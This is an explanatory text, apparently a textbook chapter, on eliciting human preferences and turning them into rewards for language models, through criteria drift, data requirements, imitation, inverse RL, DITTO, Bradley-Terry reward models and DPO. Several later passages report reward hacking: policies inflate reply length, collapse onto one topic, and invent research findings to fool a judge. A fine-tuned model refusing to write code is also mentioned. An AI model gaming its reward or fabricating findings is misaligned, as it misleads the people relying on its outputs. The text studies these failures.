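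Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, while weights inferred from earlier choices did better. This suggests that a developer may learn more by having the teacher choose between a patient reply and a brief one than by asking her whether patience matters more than brevity. For tacit requirements, the method's main weakness is its fixed list of features. If GPT-4 leaves out the feature that drives a choice, no question will be about it. Researchers also use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect for a reward model.

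Both systems relied on GPT-4 models that are now old, and later work has improved on each approach. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected information from the language model's own predicted probabilities. It did substantially better than simple prompting at 20 Questions and at inferring users' preferences. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) continues this line of work. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains the model that asks the questions. When asking about films, the trained model moved from genre and decade to directors and tone, and then to details such as special effects, an order that a human interviewer can also use.

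*TO-GATE* (2025) reports better results from training a model to avoid unhelpful questions, but GPT-4 simulated the users. Li and colleagues earlier found that simulated people reproduced the human results fairly well in tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in one about the ethics of stealing bread. Kindness to a pupil is probably closer to the ethical case, so a developer should test a model trained this way with real teachers before relying on it.

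People also differ in how they like to answer. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that responses to a system's questions varied more between users than between tasks. Only three people took part in its three-day follow-up, but it takes little effort to let the teacher try each kind of question and keep the one she finds easiest.

### Preferences that form during questioning

The discussion so far has assumed that *f* is a fixed function that questions gradually uncover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements. The paper draws on Slovic's (1995) view that people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than carrying a complete ranking of options in their heads.

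Several experimental results support this view. People may choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating. They respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reviews further examples, including experiments in which people came to value an option's features more while they were choosing it. It also points out that some questions ask for more precise answers than people can give. Most people prefer 30 days of holiday to 28, but few could say whether they like 30 days 2.5 times as much.

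Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two collections of human ratings on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers consider erratic ratings of a greeting close to meaningless, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They explain other inconsistencies differently. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, so its rating depends on which comes to mind. The researchers expect choices between clearly better and worse outputs to be much more consistent.

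Instability is a reason to ask the teacher about particular replies rather than kindness in general, and to ask why she chose one reply over another. A teacher who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, and only her explanation will show that she and the developer mean different things by the word.

If preferences form during questioning, the questioner may influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI system then helps produce the signals it is trained to satisfy, and that preferences recorded at one moment may misrepresent a person's longer-term values. Such influence is not inevitable, since Li and colleagues found that people who had answered GPT-4's questions and people who had only written a paragraph gave similar answers to the test cases. However, five minutes of questions is much less exposure than weeks of grading a model's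 output.

### Criteria drift

The clearest account of people changing their standards while grading comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The user starts with a prompt and a set of outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to, and then writes several candidate checks for each. A check is either a short program or an instruction to a judge model, a language model that grades outputs. While the candidates run, the user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen alternates between outputs that seem likely to be bad and ones that seem likely to be good. For each criterion, it keeps the check that best matches the user's marks, and it reports two measures for the whole set:

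coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check ÷ all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check ÷ all good outputs.

Improving either coverage or the false failure rate can worsen the other. For example, a set of checks that rejected everything would have perfect coverage but a false failure rate of 1. EvalGen combines the two measures into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate), which is high only when coverage is high and the false failure rate is low.

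Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had judged bad. With 16 graded examples, it produced four checks that caught about 36 of the bad descriptions (a coverage of 0.73) and wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones (a false failure rate of 0.39). An earlier, fully automatic tool needed nine checks to reach a coverage of 0.49 at the same false failure rate. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. Choosing the criteria by hand therefore helped in one task, but the checks were far from reliable in either.

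Nine practitioners then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their starting task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but to do so they had to finish the current round and start a new one. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Others became unsure whether a ban on hashtags meant the model should leave out "#Nike" entirely or write "Nike".

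Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, while one twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with previous grades. Another said that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Looking first did not always prevent drift, though. Five participants later changed their criteria, including one of the two who had graded outputs before setting any.

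The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) found something similar in a team whose teaching experts compared a chatbot's replies with a judge model's ratings of them. The experts disagreed with some of the ratings, and their criteria became more descriptive during the review. The developers later believed they had a reasonable sense of how the experts would apply the criteria, which is risky to assume while the criteria are still changing.

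*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives criteria from cases instead of asking for them at the start. It looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores. Once developers have written the resulting criteria out as a rubric, they can also use them in training.

### Discovery or influence

Suppose the teacher at first rejects every reply that does a step of the sum for the pupil, but forty replies later accepts replies that do one step. She may have discovered that she would always have allowed one step and that her first wording was too strict. Or the cases may have changed her standard, because the assistant does a step in nearly every reply and she has got used to it. Either explanation could fit the practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns.

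If she has made a discovery, the new criterion is better than the old one. But if she has adapted to the assistant, training it on the new criterion would mean judging it by its own habits.

Shankar and colleagues lean towards the second account, because participants fitted their criteria to the outputs they saw. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, and compare graders to judges, who keep refining the law as new cases arrive. But they did not run a test that could distinguish the two accounts. A developer can run one by repeating early cases and varying the order. For example, the developer can mix some of the first replies back in several days later, without labelling them as repeats. The developer can also have several teachers grade the same replies, with half of the teachers starting with the weakest replies and half with the strongest.

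| Repeated cases | Teachers who saw different orders | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements change to match the new criterion and stay changed | They end with the same criterion | Discovery | Adopt the new criterion |
| Judgements follow the quality of the replies just before | They end with different criteria | Influence | Mix strong and weak replies, and keep a few reference replies in view |
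| Judgements change in both directions | No pattern | Inconsistency | Have her judge important cases more than once |

Even if teachers see the same replies in different orders, they could all adapt to the assistant's habits. To check for this, the developer can show one group replies from a different model or replies that teachers wrote.

People can judge the same example inconsistently even when their priorities hold steady. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, and the researchers didn't know it would be repeated. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change was clearly more than noise.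 Ratings rose by 0.44 points on average, which could have been chance. Neither the position of the repeated idea nor the quality of the ideas before it had a significant effect. The importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed much the same.

Repeating an idea in both rounds also helped prevent a false conclusion. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more, so the increase was not evidence of better ideas. A teacher's ratings of a new version of the assistant need the same control. Mixing a few old replies in with the new ones shows whether the assistant has improved or she has become more lenient. She may remember some of the old replies, so it helps to use several and to leave a gap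 of weeks.

### Keeping versions and regrading

Since criteria will probably change, the developer should number each version and store it with its date, the reason for the change and the case that prompted it. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation templates for people who use judge models, recommends recording each criterion with its definition and, if it is new, how its authors validated it. Every grade should include the version number the teacher was using. Otherwise, if a training set contains two nearly identical replies with opposite labels, nobody can tell whether she was inconsistent or had changed her mind.

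When a criterion changes, the teacher regrades the earlier replies it could affect. Suppose she has graded 120 replies under the rule "do no steps for the pupil", and version 2 allows one step. She regrades the 35 replies that contain a step, plus ten of the others. If several of those ten grades also change, either the new wording has altered more than she intended or her judgement is inconsistent, and the developer should find out which before using any of the grades. The developer keeps the old grades to compare the two versions.

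Instructions to a judge model need version numbers as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines evaluation systems in which scores change although the system under test may not have changed. One of its tests keeps the same judge model but adds an instruction to choose the lower score when undecided between two. If someone made that edit without recording it, the assistant would suddenly seem to have got worse. Scoring the same stored replies with the old and new instructions helps distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the assistant.

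A new version of the assistant can make mistakes the teacher has not seen before, so the teacher may need to reconsider criteria that had seemed settled. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers already do this when marking pupils' work. They update the marking scheme as common errors appear, then go back over the scripts they have marked.

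## Collecting demonstrations and learning from them

Once the teacher's criteria are stable enough to use, the developer can ask her for more examples. Examples can be labelled data, such as street images with a box drawn around each pedestrian, or demonstrations, such as the teacher's replies to pupils' mistakes.

### Labelled examples as a specification

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue that a training set is part of the specification. They belong to a working group of engineers from firms including Airbus, Renault and the French railways. Like Salay and Czarnecki, they could not find an unambiguous definition of "pedestrian", and concluded that for some functions data may be the only way to specify what the system should do. Training can also add behaviour nobody asked for, because a model learns whatever patterns its examples contain.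 The dataset should therefore meet the standards engineers apply to written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and represent the conditions in which the system will work.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had raised the main objection four years earlier. They wrote that a training set always leaves out some of the inputs a system will meet, and that dangerous situations are especially likely to be missing because they are rare. Training does not catch errors in the examples either, since a model fitted to them will tend to reproduce those errors. As a partial answer, Salay and colleagues proposed writing requirements for the data. Engineers cannot list every pedestrian, but they can state what the images must include and check that they do. They can also measure coverage, as software testers do when they cannot test every input.

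### Data requirements for a braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote data requirements of this kind for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object in the car's path, a learned model decides from a camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it is. They also published SMIRK's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case contains 20 data requirements under four headings proposed by Ashmore and colleagues. The tutoring examples in the table are invented.

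| Heading | Example from SMIRK | Example for the tutoring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the examples match the conditions of use | Every image shows a road from a vehicle's point of view | Every mistake comes from the year groups that will use the assistant |
| Complete: they cover the full range of those conditions | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h | There are replies to every listed type of mistake, at the first to fifth attempt, for calm and upset pupils |
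| Balanced: no important group is too rare | The images represent both sexes, and both children and adults, fairly | At least 40 replies are to upset pupils |
| Accurate: the labels are right | The box around a pedestrian contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | The teacher rereads each reply a week later and would still send it |

Borg and colleagues adapted many of these requirements from an earlier project that required a "sufficient" range of examples. They replaced "sufficient" with more specific wording, which makes the data easier to check. A script then generated the scenarios. For pedestrians crossing from the left, it combined four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, giving 280 scenarios. Crossings from the right and movement along the road brought the total to 616 for each of eight simulated people, or 4,928 altogether.

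Such thorough coverage was possible because the system had to work only on empty country roads in clear daylight, with at most one upright pedestrian. The data counts as complete even though none of the eight simulated people uses a wheelchair, because completeness is always judged against a list of conditions that somebody has drawn up. A developer therefore has to elicit that list as carefully as the examples. Developers also have to decide what balanced data should mirror. Borg and colleagues roughly followed the proportions among pedestrians killed on Swedish roads, but raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5%.

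An independent team tested the detector on simulated people and shapes that were not in its training data. It met its targets for finding pedestrians but produced false alarms in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. A second model, which rejects images unlike the training data, reduced false alarms to 0.015%. It also raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. In 25 full simulations with a pedestrian, the system always braked as soon as its rules allowed, and it avoided a collision in 23.

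The weakest part of the data was the examples without pedestrians. A simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so the detector saw far less variety than it would on a real road. The team had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. Borg and colleagues say that how to write data requirements for such negative examples is still an open question. A teacher's file of good replies has a similar gap, because it contains no replies she would refuse to send.

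### Imitating demonstrations

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is imitation, which trains the policy to reproduce them. Researchers also call it behaviour cloning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

*L* = − average over demonstrations (*x*, *y*) of log π(*y* | *x*).

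Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the teacher's reply, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy would write exactly that reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a reply's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

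Small errors can compound because each step depends on the ones before it. The teacher's demonstrations show how she continues a conversation that she has handled well. If the assistant's first message confuses the pupil in a way that hers never did, she won't have demonstrated how to respond. The assistant is then more likely to make another mistake in its second message.

In the worst case, the policy gets every step wrong after its first error. Suppose the chance of a first error at each step is at most ε, and a task has *H* steps. An error at the first step spoils *H* steps, an error at the second spoils *H* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

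ε × (*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*H*(*H* + 1) ÷ 2.

With ε at 0.01, this gives 0.55 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and 2.1 in a task of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If the policy recovered after each error, the figures would be only 0.1 and 0.2. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Ross and Bagnell for this quadratic growth. It is an upper bound, and a language model trained on many confused conversations may recover well enough to make fewer errors. The developer can also reduce the problem by letting the assistant hold some practice conversations and asking the teacher to take over where they go wrong.

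### Inferring the reward behind demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain why the demonstrator wrote what she did, then trains the policy to earn that reward. The main reason for the extra work, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is that a policy that has learned the demonstrator's goal can pursue it in situations she never demonstrated.

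The method assumes that the teacher is good at her job. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, write this as an inequality: on average, an expert's outputs earn at least as much reward as those of any other policy. To make the search manageable, the developer can assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*, *y*).

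A feature *f* might be 1 if the reply ends with a question and 0 if it does not, and its weight *w* is how much that matters. If *F*ᵢ is the average value of feature *i* over many replies, the inequality becomes

*w*₁*F*₁(teacher) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(teacher) ≥ *w*₁*F*₁(π) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(π), for every policy π.

The learner has to find weights that satisfy it, but many sets of weights usually do, including one in which every weight is zero and all replies get the same score.

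The maximum-entropy form, which Shaikh and colleagues credit to Ziebart, deals with this by predicting how often the teacher would write each reply:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ τ) ÷ *Z*(*x*).

Here π₀ is the model before training, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller τ gives the reward more weight relative to the original model's probabilities. Replies with a higher reward become more likely, but other replies remain possible, so the teacher does not have to be perfect. The learner chooses the weights that make her actual replies most probable. Setting all the weights to zero amounts to predicting that she writes exactly like the original model, which fits badly if she writes differently.

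The learner compares the policy's averages with the teacher's. If 90% of the teacher's replies end with a question and only 40% of the policy's do, the learner raises the weight on questions. The policy then ends more replies with questions, and the weight stops rising when the two averages match. The formula gives the policy that changes the original model least while matching the teacher's averages. If the original model assigns every reply the same probability, this is also the matching policy with the highest entropy, which gives the method its name.

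### When demonstrations fit several rewards

Suppose the teacher has written 50 replies, all under 30 words and all ending with a question. The developer uses two features, one for being short and one for ending with a question. The table shows the score for each kind of reply under three possible rewards.

| Reply | Only shortness matters | Only the question matters | Both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
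| Short, with a question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, no question | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Long, with a question | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long, no question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards give her kind of reply the highest score, so all three satisfy the inequality. Another 50 replies of the same kind would not help choose between them. But the choice matters, because under the first reward the assistant could earn the highest score with "No, it's 5/6".

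The maximum-entropy method would usually raise both weights, since her replies have more of both features than the policy's. This in effect assumes that she cares about anything she does consistently, but she may keep replies short only because she types slowly.

To separate the explanations, the developer needs a case in which she cannot have both features. Suppose a pupil doesn't see why 1/2 equals 3/6. A useful question would have to follow a description of a cake cut into six slices, which takes 70 words, while a short reply could only state the rule. If she writes the long reply with the question, then

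*w*(question) ≥ *w*(short),

and shortness cannot be all that matters. If she writes the short reply, the inequality is reversed and the question cannot be all that matters. The developer should repeat this with different topics, because she might have chosen the long reply for the cake rather than the question.

Even then, the feature that lost might matter a little. The developer can show her one of her own short replies beside a longer version with the same question, and ask whether she would be as happy to send the longer one. Comparisons like this can narrow the possible rewards further than demonstrations alone.

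### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues' method, DITTO, gets comparisons without asking people for them, by assuming that a person's demonstration is better than anything the model writes for the same task.

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have the model write several outputs for each demonstrated task.
3. Make pairs in which the first output counts as better. In 70% of pairs, a demonstration beats an output from the current model. In 20%, it beats one from an earlier version, and in 10%, an output from a later version beats one from an earlier version.
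4. Adjust the model to make the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, then return to step 2.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry model to the policy's own probabilities and so needs no separate reward model. Four demonstrations can produce hundreds of pairs. Some pairs will be wrong, because the model sometimes writes a good output and a later version is not always better than an earlier one. Fresh outputs were still important, since DITTO's win rate on one set of tests fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when Shaikh and colleagues generated outputs only once, at the start.

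They also ran a user study with 16 people, many of them doctoral students who were used to writing prompts. Each person chose four kinds of email and wrote two demonstrations for two of them, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4. For the other two kinds, participants compared pairs of emails without knowing which method had produced them, making 320 judgements in all. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won.

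| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 68.8% |

DITTO and fine-tuning used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, so four demonstrations made up for a large difference in ability. The users' own prompts did worse than their demonstrations, as one would expect if much of what they wanted was hard to put into words. All the models are now old, however. The users were also judging emails in their own style, whereas a teacher needs replies that suit her pupil, which replies that sound like her may not do.

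The study also suggests that developers can collect demonstrations with less work by having people edit a model's drafts. People changed nearly half of GPT-4's draft on average, so their edits still revealed a lot about what they wanted. But they may leave in features of the draft that they would not have chosen themselves. A developer could check for this by having the teacher write some replies from scratch and comparing their length and tone with those of the edited ones.

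DITTO took 15 minutes, compared with two for fine-tuning, and the resulting models sometimes refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added training when the models were used for other tasks solved that problem.

### Rewards that change with the policy

Zeng and colleagues used a similar idea in 2025 but trained a separate reward model. They alternated between training the reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's latest outputs and training the policy to earn a higher score. In a summarising task, a small model trained to imitate 10,000 summaries from a larger model won 24% of comparisons against that model. Learning a reward from the same summaries raised this to 33%. Other researchers had already trained the larger model on human preferences, so human comparisons still influenced the results indirectly.

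In a second test, they learned a reward model from a collection of dialogues. It picked the better of two replies 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for the model it started from. On safety questions, though, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about as good as guessing. One possible reason is that the reward model learned little from the dialogues about which replies to reject as unsafe.

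*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows why the reward has to keep changing. The researchers built a reward from eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They trained a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's replies, and gave the policy more reward when its replies were more like demonstrations. When they trained the classifier once and froze it, it favoured longer replies, and the policy's replies grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the policy's replies as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. When the researchers kept retraining the classifier on the policy's latest replies, length stayed near 648 tokens.

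A judge model compared each trained policy's replies with the original model's. Leaving out ties, a policy trained only by imitation won 79.0% of comparisons. Adding the frozen reward reduced this to 58.1%, and adding the retrained one increased it to 85.8%. Using the retrained reward without imitating first gave only 72.1%, so the two methods worked best together. The advantage was less clear with a second model, for which simply rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness worked better. Language models wrote all the demonstrations, so the results may differ with human ones.

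Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, replaced the named features with a language model as judge. The judge learns to estimate the probability that an answer is a reference answer rather than the policy's, and this probability is the policy's only reward. They tested the method on three tasks whose answers a program could check, but did not give the judge the program's results. The table shows the share of correct answers with the best judge for each task.

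| Task | Imitation | Reward from the checking program | Reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Edit a program so that a sum reaches a target | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Work out a molecule's formula from a text code | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The judge's reward worked about as well as the checking program's on the first two tasks, though Bou and colleagues trained for longer with the judge's. Imitation probably failed at multiplication because the reference answers gave only the product, which left the policy no working to learn from. Reinforcement learning lets the policy try out its own working. Imitation was the best method for the chemistry task, where working seems to matter less, so it is worth trying first. The size of the judge also mattered, and with a much smaller one the score on the programming task was 71.8%.

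A frozen judge also caused problems when Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write research paper abstracts. They rewarded abstracts that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, mistook for real biomedical ones. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

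The final test was closest to a tacit requirement. The policy wrote abstracts for medical grant proposals from the title alone, and people who had a biomedical doctorate or were studying for one tried to tell them from real ones. They picked the wrong abstract 55% of the time, slightly more often than if they had guessed. Five judge models did better, picking the wrong abstract about 35% of the time. When three leading commercial models wrote the abstracts, people picked the wrong one between 21% and 37% of the time.

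These abstracts were convincing partly because they described preliminary findings that the policy had made up. The reward measured only how much an abstract resembled a real one, and real ones report findings. A tutoring assistant trained this way might learn to praise the pupil's attempt and end with a question, as the teacher does, but ask questions that don't help. To catch this, the teacher has to read the replies herself and judge whether they help.

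## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

The developer can record the teacher's judgements of the assistant's replies as comparisons, each stating which of two replies to the same message is better. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the main reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But each comparison shows only which reply she preferred, not why or by how much, so the developer needs many of them.

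### The training loop

In the loop introduced earlier, the teacher picks the better of two replies, the reward model learns to predict her choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The loop then repeats with replies from the changed policy. The software should show each pair in random order so the developer can check whether she favours whichever reply comes first. It should also let her answer "equal" or "cannot compare".

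These two answers need separate buttons because the developer uses them differently in training. If two replies ask the pupil nearly the same question, the teacher answers "equal", and the reward model should learn to give them similar scores. If she cannot work out what the pupil meant, she has no opinion for the model to learn, so the developer leaves that pair out.

### From counts to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a score *s* and predicts choices from the gap between two scores:

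*P*(A beats B) = exp(*s*(A)) ÷ (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero.

The gap between two replies, estimated from their comparisons alone, is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. In an invented example, 20 teachers compare three replies to the pupil who wrote 2/5. Reply A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, a gap of ln(15/5) = ln 3, or 1.10. B beats C in 12 of 20, a gap of ln(12/8) = ln 1.5, or 0.41. The gaps add up, so A should be ln 4.5 above C and should beat it with probability 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%, which is 16 or 17 of 20 comparisons.

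Now suppose the teachers compare A with C and choose A only 11 times. No set of scores can reproduce all three results exactly, so fitting the model to all 60 comparisons gives scores that only approximate them.

| Pair | Observed wins out of 20 | Predicted from the first two pairs | Predicted after fitting all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| B over C | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| A over C | 11 | 16.4 | 13 |

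The fitted model scores B and C equally, although the teachers preferred B when they saw the two together. This mismatch could be due to chance. Even if a single score described the teachers perfectly, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in nine with 20 comparisons per pair. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same proportions, it would occur less than one time in a thousand.

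If the mismatch persists, a single score per reply is the wrong way to describe the teachers' preferences. Perhaps A and B both ask a question, A more warmly, while C works out the sum. Teachers might judge by tone when two replies use the same method, and ignore tone when the methods differ. A would then do well against B, but no better than B against C. Alternatively, the teachers may belong to groups with different standards, so that one score fits neither group. A larger neural network would not solve either problem, because it would still give each reply one score.

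The model also treats a 75% win rate as a weak preference, which is not always right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when someone's choice varies because she weighs legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next. They reject it when she has no preference, or when her choice depends on surface wording or the order of the options. The formula does not distinguish these cases, so the developer has to repeat some pairs with the order or wording changed.

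### Fitting the reward model

A reward model calculates a score *r*(*x*, *y*) from the text of the pupil's message *x* and the reply *y*, so it can score replies that teachers never compared. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a common way to build one. The developer takes a language model, which already represents much of a text's meaning, and adds a final layer that turns this representation into a single number. That layer starts with random weights, and training on the comparisons adjusts them.

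Training makes the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss = − sum over comparisons of [*μ*(1) log *P*(1 beats 2) + *μ*(2) log *P*(2 beats 1)].

Here *μ* is 1 for the reply the teacher picked and 0 for the other, or one half for each if she called them equal. A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward model gave her choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave her choice only 0.1. For a tie, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model predicts 50%, so training on ties moves the two replies' scores closer together.

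People sometimes click the wrong button, and under the basic formula one mistake can add a lot to the loss. If the model is 99.9% sure that one reply is better and the teacher picks the other by mistake, that comparison adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as 65 comparisons that the model predicted correctly with 90% confidence. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A predicted probability of *P* becomes 0.9*P* + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%, so one mistake adds at most 3.0. The assumed error rate is the same for every pair because someone who clicks without looking is as likely to get an easy pair wrong as a hard one.

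Some developers also remove unreliable raters, but this can change the conclusions the data appears to support. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent people from a collection of harm ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These were ratings rather than comparisons, but a developer who filters comparisons should likewise check how many majority choices change.

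### Training the policy on the score

The reward model has learned from replies that the original policy wrote. If training takes the policy far from these, the reward model has to guess, and reinforcement learning will find replies whose scores are too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* limits this with a penalty. The policy earns

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)),

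where π₀ is again the model before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the original model to write a certain reply. Since log 20 is 3.0, that reply loses 0.6 points and is worth writing only if its score makes up for the loss. Averaged over the policy's replies, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Because scores have no natural scale either, the researchers first adjusted them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, so that a given β would have a consistent effect.

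The penalty also lets direct preference optimisation, which DITTO uses, work without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises reward after the penalty has the same form as the maximum-entropy formula for learning from demonstrations, π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges this formula to express the reward through the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the result as *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*). Both replies in a comparison answer the same message, so the *Z* term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy's own probabilities.

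Direct preference optimization removes the reinforcement learning loop, which makes training much simpler, but the developer no longer has a separate reward model that could score new replies, filter bad ones or be tested separately. The basic method also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it has no built-in way to detect new kinds of mistake as the policy starts making them. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well its policies handle unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained on an explicit reward model.

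### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues applied this loop to modern neural networks in 2017. Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but mostly for simple tasks with hand-written features. In their experiments, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's total score was the sum of those scores.

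The researchers first used tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the policy during training and used to measure success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward, though results varied more. In one task, human judgements worked better than simulated judgements based on the programmed reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. Seven Atari video games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy learned most of them to some degree but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

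Then they tried behaviour for which no programmed reward existed. From about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and the evidence of success is a video. With the same method, another robot learned to run on one leg, and a policy learned to keep level with other cars in a racing game instead of overtaking them.

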